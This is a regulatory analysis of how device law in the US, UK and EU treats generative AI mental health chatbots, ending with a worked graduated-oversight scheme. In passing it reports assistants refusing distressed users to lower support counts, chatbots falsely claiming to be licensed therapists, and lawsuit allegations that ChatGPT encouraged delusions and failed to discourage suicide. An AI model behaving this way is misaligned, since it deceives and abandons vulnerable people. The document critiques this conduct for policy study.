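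Speakers at the advisory meeting disagreed about whether generative wellness products are low risk. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, said that well-designed ones can remain so under the existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied that wellness and mental health products overlap, and that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. The case reports and conversation logs support Zuckerman on that point, but they don't show how often a wellness chatbot makes a crisis worse, and judging the risk requires knowing that.

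The law and the guidance also differ slightly in how they treat risk. The law's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software, as quoted in the guidance, has no condition about risk, but the FDA considers risk in explaining why the relaxing music isn't a device. The maker of a stress-relief chatbot could therefore argue that its product isn't legally a device even if it proved dangerous.

Under a new passage in the FDA's guidance, products are not general wellness products if their labelling, user interface or functionality includes references to specific diseases. If this applied to chatbots, it could exclude almost any assistant, because almost all of them will discuss depression when a user brings it up. But the FDA probably did not mean it to cover every conversation about illness, since the passage comes in a discussion of products that measure the body, and the same guidance allows some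 claims that mention a disease.

### What the advisory committee discussed

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, began by saying that the meeting would cover only products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions, and would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Several invited and public speakers discussed general assistants anyway, but the FDA did not ask the committee about them.

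Those questions concerned a hypothetical chatbot, built on a language model, that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. It is for adults aged 22 or over who are not in therapy. In the scenario, a patient with major depression has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes the chatbot, and the patient uses it alone at home.

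Members thought such a product could reach people who wait months for care or live far from a clinic. They also listed many ways it could fail, including missed signs of self-harm, invented advice and overuse. They wanted trials to compare it with something better than a waitlist and to enroll participants who resemble real patients. They also wanted outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as daily functioning, and a count of how often the chatbot misses a safety problem.

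*FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that the psychiatrist John Torous suggested possible comparisons including medication, a walk, and a chatbot conversation about something non-medical. He also said regulators should assume the worst about chatbots and require proof that each one avoids the worst outcomes.

The committee also wanted close supervision. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records agreement that a clinician should fully evaluate patients, including for physical causes of their symptoms, before prescribing the chatbot. The committee also wanted each patient to have a plan for what to do if they got worse. Members suggested a button in the app that would connect the patient to further help. One member, the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman, said he would want regular reports on any patient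 he had prescribed the chatbot to, as he would expect from a therapist.

The FDA then asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription, first to people with a diagnosis and then to people the chatbot itself would diagnose. Members became more worried at each step. They would consider non-prescription use only for mild depression, and they doubted that current AI could rule out other illnesses or reliably detect suicidal thoughts. They were most uneasy about a version that would diagnose and treat several conditions, and about use by anyone aged 21 or under.

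Ray Dorsey, another member, asked for years of safety data from thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands might use a non-prescription version. Even a study of 3,000 people with no suicide attempts would be compatible, by the rule of three, with 300 attempts among 300,000 users.

Some speakers warned against too much caution. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the development of Therabot, opposed rigid rules that tie each product to one diagnosis or require a prescription, since many patients have several conditions and many people already use unregulated language models. He has an interest in the outcome, but his point is fair. The patient in the FDA's scenario could open ChatGPT that evening without an evaluation, a safety plan or a prescription. More patients will probably do that if demanding rules keep most purpose-built products off the market.

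### What the FDA has authorised since

At the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. It had also authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices without AI, most of which required a prescription. After an August 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,500 but that none was "generative AI-enabled". By that account, the FDA has still not authorised a generative chatbot to treat any mental health condition.

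The statement seems to conflict with news of a diabetes app called UpDoc. The law firm Steptoe reports that the FDA cleared the app in December 2025, and that its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Patients talk to the app, which guides them through insulin dose changes under a plan their doctor has set.

The two accounts are compatible if the FDA classifies the app by its dosing function. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, the language model only handles the conversation, and the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. This is the most likely explanation, although neither the spokesperson nor Steptoe gives it. It would also limit what the clearance means for mental health, because a therapy chatbot treats people through conversation, so its developers can't separate the conversation from the treatment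 as they can in a diabetes app.

Some generative products can reach patients without authorisation before sale through the FDA's TEMPO pilot, in which selected companies collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. Limbic also makes the therapy app that did no better than a workbook in McFadyen and colleagues' trial. The FDA also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices.

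### The UK test

In Great Britain, too, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. The label, instructions and promotional materials establish this *intended purpose*. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

MHRA guidance, updated in July 2026, adds a functionality test, so mental health software needs both a medical purpose and enough functionality to count as a device. A digital leaflet about depression has a health-related purpose but only displays text, while a program that analyses a person's answers and adapts a treatment to them has much more functionality. A language model that writes a new reply to every message should pass this test easily, so whether an assistant counts as a device will usually depend on its intended purpose.

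The MHRA applied this approach to language models in a 2023 statement. It said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer doesn't claim that people can use it for medical purposes. A model is likely to be a device if its developer builds, adapts or directs it towards a medical purpose, or claims that it has one. A blog post in which the developer praised a general assistant for relieving users' depression could therefore cast doubt on whether the assistant still falls outside the definition.

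### The EU test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition, which also includes predicting disease. Under its preamble, software for general purposes is not a device, even when used in a hospital, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. Regulators establish the intended purpose from the label, instructions, sales materials and statements, and from what the manufacturer specifies in its clinical evaluation.

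The EU guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11 revision 1, turns the definition into a series of questions. Two of them are whether the software does more with data than store it, transmit it or run a simple search, and whether it does so to benefit individual people. An assistant that replies to someone's worries meets both conditions. The remaining question is whether its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

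The guidance also says that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a device. Risk matters later, in determining how strict the requirements are. A dangerous wellbeing chatbot can therefore fall outside EU device law while a fairly harmless treatment app falls inside it. In the US, by contrast, a product must be low-risk to avoid regulatory scrutiny under the general wellness policy.

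Actual use also has less influence in Europe. Unlike section 801.4, the UK and EU definitions of intended purpose do not mention a company's knowledge of how people use its product. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a system for recording human brain activity did not need certification as a medical device if its maker had not intended it for medical use. That case concerned the EU's older device law, but the current definition still depends on what the manufacturer intends.

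### Four products under three systems

Suppose a company sells the same language model as four products. The first is a general assistant with no health claims. The company advertises the second for stress, gives the third a "therapist" mode, and says the fourth treats anxiety disorder.

| Product | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health claim | Probably not a device, though known medical use could count as evidence | Unlikely to be a device | Not a device |
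| Advertised for stress | Not a device if all its claims avoid disease | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "Therapist" mode | Uncertain: depends on the name, design and marketing together | Probably a device if the company presents the mode as treatment | Probably a device if the company presents the mode as treatment |
| Said to treat anxiety disorder | A device | A device | A device |

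In practice, an assistant with no health claim is not regulated as a medical device in the US, the UK or the EU, even if many people talk to it about their depression. In the US this is partly the FDA's choice, because section 801.4 would allow the agency to argue that the assistant is a device. In the UK and the EU, a regulator would first have to find a medical purpose in something the company has written or said.

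Advertising the assistant for stress barely affects its regulatory status. Stress management is on the FDA's list of wellness claims, and European law treats wellbeing software as an ordinary product. The company would take a greater risk if it added that the assistant was "clinically proven to reduce anxiety symptoms". A regulator could read that as a claim to treat a disorder, even if customers see little difference between it and stress relief.

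The therapist mode is the hardest to classify. Therapists treat disorders, so the name suggests a medical purpose, much as "CardioCalm" suggests an effect on the heart. But people also see therapists about grief or a failing marriage, and the company could say that the mode offers only a style of conversation. When the committee discussed the non-prescription chatbot, Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America said it sounded more like a wellness app, and that the FDA would have to define therapy before it could regulate such a product. The company's argument would be much weaker if the assistant in this mode asked about symptoms, suggested a diagnosis and gave exercises to treat it.

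A therapist mode may be just a hidden instruction to the model, which any user of the first product can also type. The replies could be identical, but only the company's instruction is evidence of what the company intends. US state law may restrict the mode even if the FDA does not. Steptoe notes that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and that Rhode Island followed in June 2026.

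The product for anxiety disorder is a device in all three systems, and a disclaimer would not change that. To get authorisation in the US, the company could try to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If the product were a new type of device with low to moderate risk, the company would ask the FDA to create a classification for it. A high-risk device would need full approval. The existing category for computerised behavioural therapy covers products that patients use alongside supervised care, so a stand-alone chatbot would probably need a new classification or full approval.

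## Deciding when actual use should trigger oversight

A general-purpose assistant can support far more distressed people than any authorised device and still fall outside medical device law, because its maker claims no medical purpose. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, according to Digital Health Insights. If one in 20 of them asks about mental health, that is 11.5 million people. OpenAI doesn't need the FDA's authorisation to serve them, but a start-up would normally need it to sell a chatbot to 1,000 people as a treatment for depression.

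ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is a borderline case. Users can upload their health records, and it helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. OpenAI's announcement says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two student authors at the Harvard health law centre, argues that the FDA should regulate it as a device anyway, because people will predictably use it to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor.

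The FDA can already treat a company's knowledge of how people actually use its product as evidence of the use it intends, but no rule specifies how much use is enough to bring the product under oversight. A *trigger* would be a stated condition for doing so. Regulators could base one on the maker's claims, the product's design, the volume of support use, users' vulnerability or measured harm.

### What could set oversight off

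Claims are the easiest trigger to apply because a company knows in advance whether it has made one, and an official can check by reading an advertisement. False treatment claims can also do harm, because someone who believes that an app treats depression may stop looking for other help. But the company decides what to claim, so it largely decides whether device law applies. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, written for the research institute Data & Society. They found that language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose "wellness" or "companionship" labels to avoid device rules.

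Regulators can inspect a product's design before release, and some features plainly invite people to use it for support. In a comment to the FDA, Stanford HAI (2025) cites Character.AI's "Trauma Therapist" and Meta AI Studio's "My Therapist" as examples. Singh and colleagues think a wellness label no longer matches the risk once a chatbot imitates a clinician or delivers structured therapy.

Most features of a general assistant have many uses, which makes them hard to use as triggers for oversight. Memory, for example, lets the assistant recall a user's divorce, but also the layout of their spreadsheet. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. A therapist persona is a better trigger because it has few uses besides support, although any user can create one by typing an instruction.

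The student authors go further by treating missing guardrails as a design choice that shows medical intent. That argument would also cover a search engine, which lets anyone look up a blemish on their arm. Their better argument is that ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to a person's own records, which a medical website does not do.

The volume of support use matters because total harm depends on both the size of a risk and the number of people who face it. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a trigger based on user numbers. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks that include harm to people's mental wellbeing.

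But the number of users is a poor guide to the risk each one faces. Suppose an assistant has 30 million support users and causes one additional serious event per 100,000 of them, or 300 events. Suppose also that a small companion app has 50,000 users and causes one per 500, or 100 events. A trigger set at a million users would apply to the assistant but not to the app, even though the app's risk per user is 200 times as high.

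A trigger based on vulnerability would apply to the app if most of its users were teenagers or people with serious illnesses. At the FDA's November 2025 hearing, Sneha Dave of the advocacy group Generation Patient asked the agency to regulate AI companions as medical devices, because many teenagers and young adults with chronic conditions use them. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies not to offer autonomous AI therapy to children and adolescents until trials had shown that it was safe and effective in adults.

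To apply such a trigger, though, a company has to find out which users are vulnerable. Unless the trigger is based on age, the company has to infer diagnoses from private conversations. The American Psychiatric Association (2025) warned in a presentation that the main US health privacy laws don't protect the sensitive information that wellness products collect. A company might also comply by turning vulnerable people away.

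Of the possible triggers for oversight, measured harm is closest to what regulators want to prevent, and it doesn't depend on an assistant's label, features or popularity. But it triggers oversight only after people have been harmed. It also requires evidence that the assistant contributed to the harm, which case reports and raw counts can't provide. A company that looks carefully for harm will also find more of it, which makes that company more likely to trigger oversight.

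### How a trigger could backfire

The easiest way for a company to reduce support use is to refuse requests for support. OpenAI's usage policy already prohibits using its products for medical advice or any other advice that requires a professional licence, as Law360 reported in 2025. If ChatGPT enforced such a rule strictly, someone who wrote at 3 a.m. about a panic attack might get only a phone number. Some people would call it, but others would close the app or move to a less careful product.

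Stanford HAI assumes that people will keep finding ways to use language models for mental health support regardless of the rules, so it recommends rules that reduce harm. A trigger for oversight should count all requests for support, including those the assistant refuses, so that refusing doesn't lower the count. Audits should also mark an abrupt refusal as a failure. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports a version of this idea, asking the FDA to consider the harm from sending people to a doctor unnecessarily as well as the harm from failing to send them.

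A trigger based on reported events could also lead companies to stop measuring. OpenAI chose to publish its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, while a rival that has never made such an estimate has no figure to explain. Suppose 100 serious events a year follow conversations with each of two assistants. One company investigates thoroughly and reports 80 of them, while the other has a tiny safety team and reports 10. If oversight begins at 50 reported events, only the more careful company faces it.

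A trigger that relies on voluntary figures may discourage companies from measuring, which is a strong objection to it. The objection is much weaker if every large company has to run the same audit and regulators treat missing data as if the company had crossed the threshold. Measurement therefore has to be mandatory before regulators penalize companies for the results. It is harder to prevent assistants from refusing distressed users, because a company may still decide that helping them is not worth the trouble.

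### Who wants the rules to change

Most critics of the current rules agree that the wellness category is too broad, but they disagree about whether to expand device law or create separate rules alongside it. Dave's proposal would expand device law. Public Citizen and the National Center for Health Research focused on how much evidence to require for products that are already devices. In its testimony, Public Citizen also questioned the hearing's main scenario, asking why people with a diagnosis as serious as major depression were refusing standard care.

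Abrams warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous product, its maker may use the authorisation to defend itself against lawsuits over harm. This problem applies to any premarket review, so stricter oversight could leave some injured users with less recourse than they have now.

Stanford HAI's proposals depend less on whether an assistant counts as a device. Companies would have to report how they test their models and handle crises, and a trusted third party would evaluate the models. The suggested precedent is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition systems that their makers submit. Outside testers would also get access to the version users see, because it can behave differently from the version companies offer to developers.

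Stanford HAI also wants companies to designate a separate "therapy" version of their chatbots, with stricter safety rules. This would suit people who seek therapy, but it would do less for someone who ends up discussing a personal problem while using the assistant for something else, unless the assistant automatically moved that conversation to the stricter version.

Two researchers who spoke at the hearing, William Agnew and Desmond Ong, told the FDA that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. They asked for action against such claims and for better evaluation. Their request is narrower than regulating every assistant people confide in, and probably the easiest to justify.

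According to the FDA's summary, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI defended the current wellness rules and asked the committee not to support overly prescriptive new ones. When a committee member asked how Slingshot separates wellness from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices telling users that Ash cannot diagnose and that they need professional care alongside it. These notices are useful, but they only show what the company told users. A trigger based on actual use would depend on whether those users had any other care.

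Medical associations want clearer boundaries and more evidence. In a November letter, the American Psychiatric Association (2025) described oversight of AI medical devices as fragmented and often inconsistent. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association urged policymakers to create a public list of mental health tools that the FDA has cleared, so that people can tell them from products that reach the market through enforcement discretion. Such a list would help people choosing among apps, but someone already talking to ChatGPT is unlikely to consult it.

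### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. The introductory page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two axes, with risk rising along each. The first is what the software does, and it has four levels. The software can give information without directing anyone, direct an action, take an action under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

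Suppose a man asks an assistant about the common side effects of his antidepressant. The answer gives information, and a small error would probably have limited consequences. He then writes that the drug makes him feel numb, and the assistant tells him to stop taking it today. That directs an action with potentially severe consequences. The FDA acknowledges that adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive, and the Chamber accepts this. The two axes describe the change in risk well, but an open-ended assistant can move across most of the range on both in two messages. A regulator would therefore have to rate particular functions or conversations, or rate the whole product by its riskiest use.

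To evaluate products before sale, the FDA is considering a *competency assessment* loosely based on how doctors train, qualify and practise under supervision. The first part, benchmarking, would test the product's knowledge, reasoning and safety on reusable sets of cases. The second, clinical confirmation, would then check how it performs with people, for example through actors playing patients, prospective studies, or *shadow deployment*, in which the software processes real cases but nobody acts on its output.

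For a therapy chatbot, clinical confirmation matters more than the benchmark, since nobody has shown that higher benchmark scores leave users better off. Shadow deployment would also provide little evidence of whether a conversation helps, because no patient talks to the chatbot during it. Prospective studies would suit such a product best, but they are the slowest and most expensive of the methods Lenz lists.

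The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for close monitoring afterwards. Monitoring methods include repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples, and checks for declining performance. The FDA's guidance already allows later data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but Lenz doubts the agency would readily accept this exchange because, in her firm's experience, it has been reluctant to do so. At the 2025 hearing, Abrams opposed the exchange for mental health tools, arguing that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

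For general assistants, the most important issue is whether a function counts as a device, and the FDA's discussion paper leaves this open. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the framework doesn't help developers decide. The FDA notes only that some or all of the generative AI functions now appearing in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its device oversight.

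General models come in only as components of other companies' products. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give the FDA a file on its model, and a device maker could refer to that file in its own application. The device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. This would help a start-up that builds a depression treatment on a GPT model but would create no duties for OpenAI regarding ChatGPT itself.

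Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

### What commenters told the FDA

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

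Provider groups argued that the companies that make generative AI devices should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate both (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is even stronger when someone uses a general assistant for support, since no clinician chose the product or is watching the conversation.

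The positions resemble those in an earlier FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices in real use, which drew more than 100 comments. Healthcare Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules.

The Chamber's comment addresses triggers most directly. The Chamber, whose members include developers of general-purpose models, wants the FDA to decide whether each software function is legally a device before rating its risk. It also asks the agency to clarify that using generative AI, working in a clinical setting or adding safeguards does not settle whether a function is a device. It argues that a high risk rating should not automatically determine a product's regulatory route.

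The Chamber also warns that sharp cut-offs encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk, so requirements should rise gradually with risk. This is a good argument, and it also applies to the boundary the Chamber wants to keep. A wellness chatbot that adds the words "treats anxiety disorder" to its website goes from almost no device duties to a full set of them, even though its replies haven't changed. The same reasoning supports some light duties for products that fall below the legal definition of a device.

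### The UK commission and the mental health sandbox

The UK has made more progress in deciding how to regulate AI in healthcare than in deciding which chatbots count as healthcare. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) appeared in September, after an inquiry led by a hospital doctor and a general practitioner. More than 12,000 people contributed, according to the press release *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*.

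The commission concluded that regulation should be more proportionate, continue throughout a product's life, and cover the whole health system. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports its finding that current approaches mostly suit products that stay the same and that regulators can assess at one point in time. One remedy is staged authorisation, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026).

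Staged authorisation could speed up access to a purpose-built therapy chatbot while keeping it under supervision. It wouldn't by itself affect ChatGPT, which doesn't need authorisation. Continuous monitoring would suit general assistants better, but the MHRA would first need a legal basis for requiring it from companies whose products aren't medical devices.

On 23 November the MHRA and NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, opened a regulatory sandbox for AI in mental health, where developers and regulators work out together how to evaluate new products. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research suggesting that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. It adds that some of these chatbots may have medical purposes and be subject to device regulation, "while others may not".

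That sentence describes the gap, but the sandbox doesn't close it, because developers apply to join and a company that says its assistant has no medical purpose has little reason to apply. Methods developed there, such as ways to test a chatbot that keeps changing, could still be useful for general assistants if a later law covered those assistants.

### Routes outside device law

In the US, Illinois and Rhode Island have passed laws that restrict AI therapy whether or not the assistant is a medical device. Illinois forbids companies to provide, advertise or offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. This prohibition is aimed at therapy services, so it's less clear whether the law covers a general-purpose assistant.

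California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, applies more broadly, to systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Because the definition is based on what a product can do, it could include a general assistant that its maker never described as a companion. Companies must report their suicide protocols and related statistics to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. Stanford HAI calls this a step in the right direction but wants standardised reports that researchers can use. New York's law also uses design criteria, including whether a product remembers past conversations and asks unprompted questions about emotions.

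The Petrie-Flom Center counted more than 200 AI statutes in 48 states by May 2026, most of them narrow laws on transparency, consumer protection or child safety. Their future is uncertain because an executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 authorised the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome.

Consumer protection law covers misleading claims whether or not they are medical. The New York Times' *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that Arthur Evans, head of the American Psychological Association, warned a Federal Trade Commission panel about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. He cited court cases involving two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. Law360 reports that in August 2025 the Texas attorney general began investigating the marketing of chatbots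 as mental health tools.

State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI, first Florida in June 2026 and then eight more states on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

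These suits could cover conduct that device law misses, because a company can avoid every medical claim and still mislead people about safety. A state that sues over deceptive marketing generally doesn't have to prove that the product caused a particular death, as a bereaved family would. But lawsuits come after the harm and produce rules one case at a time. They can also force a company to hand over its internal studies, which may expose neglect or discourage other companies from running such studies.

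The EU AI Act offers a few more routes to oversight. It bans subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't aim to distort behaviour, so it can't escape the ban by stating a harmless purpose. However, ordinary over-agreement with users may not count as such a technique, and a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely.

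The Act also requires companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. EU officials may consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to classify it this way, so actual use can already affect a company's duties. But these duties mainly concern large-scale risks from the model.

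### A graduated trigger, worked through

Regulators can use several triggers and attach different device rules to each. In this hypothetical scheme, each stage imposes a heavier duty than the last and requires stronger evidence. The thresholds are for one country and are only illustrative.

| Stage | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 million people a month seek support, or 20,000 if the product offers a therapist or companion character | Publish audited counts, accept reports of harm and pass on serious cases |
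| Independent study | 5 million people a month seek support, or clinicians find dangerous replies in more than 2% of sampled conversations about suicide risk | Pay for a study that outsiders design and run |
| Premarket review | The study finds more serious harm than in its comparison group | Show a regulator evidence before using a new model for support conversations |

The small companion app with 50,000 users would have to report under this scheme, because the threshold is lower for companion apps. People whose requests are refused still count as seeking support, and an unsafe refusal counts as a dangerous reply. A company that doesn't provide data for an audit moves to the next stage.

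The US FDA couldn't impose the first two stages on an assistant that isn't legally a device, so Congress or a state would have to create them. The reporting stage is the easiest to justify because it costs little compared with running an assistant for millions of people, and without it nobody outside the company can tell whether a stricter duty is necessary.

Measurement errors could wrongly trigger the reporting stage. Suppose an assistant has 20 million monthly users, of whom 600,000 seek support. Its classifier detects 90% of them, or 540,000 people, but also wrongly labels 0.1% of other conversations as support. If the other 19.4 million users each have 30 conversations a month, each has about a 3% chance of at least one false label, so the classifier wrongly counts about 582,000 of them. The total of 1.12 million crosses the threshold, although the true figure is well below it.

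An audit can correct the count if it measures both kinds of error:

true share = (labelled share − false-label rate) / (detection rate − false-label rate)

Here that is (5.6% − 3%) / (90% − 3%), or about 3%, which gives the correct 600,000. The auditors would have to estimate the false-label rate from a sample. If they checked 1,000 people who hadn't sought support, their estimate would usually fall between 2% and 4%, and the corrected count between about 370,000 and 820,000, still below a million. A classifier can also undercount. One that found only 60% of support users and made no false labels would count 900,000 when the true number was 1.5 million.

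The harm threshold is easier to cross by chance because dangerous replies are rare. Suppose clinicians review 500 conversations every quarter and the true rate of dangerous replies is 1.5%, below the 2% limit. The sample would still exceed 2% by chance in about 14% of quarters, giving the company a 45% chance of triggering the second stage at least once in a year. Reviewing 5,000 conversations a quarter would reduce the quarterly chance to about 0.2%. At ten minutes per conversation, this would take clinicians roughly 830 hours a quarter, which a company with 20 million users could afford to pay for.

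A larger sample doesn't correct mistakes by the reviewers. If the true rate is 1% but reviewers mark 1.5% of acceptable replies as dangerous, they will report about 2.5% however many conversations they read. Requiring two clinicians to flag a reply independently would remove many of these false alarms, but would also miss some dangerous replies that only one of them noticed.

The last stage needs the strictest evidence because it can delay a product. The regulator should name the study's main outcome in advance, since a harmless assistant tested for several kinds of harm could fail on one by chance. It should also require a minimum effect size, so that a very large study doesn't trigger a review over a trivial difference.

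Premarket review could prolong harm by keeping a dangerous model in use while officials examine its safer replacement. An existing FDA tool, the *predetermined change control plan*, could help. It lets the agency approve in advance the kinds of changes a device maker may make and how the maker must test them. Under a similar plan, a company could release a model that handled crises better as soon as it passed the agreed tests, but would have to wait for review before releasing a new companion persona.
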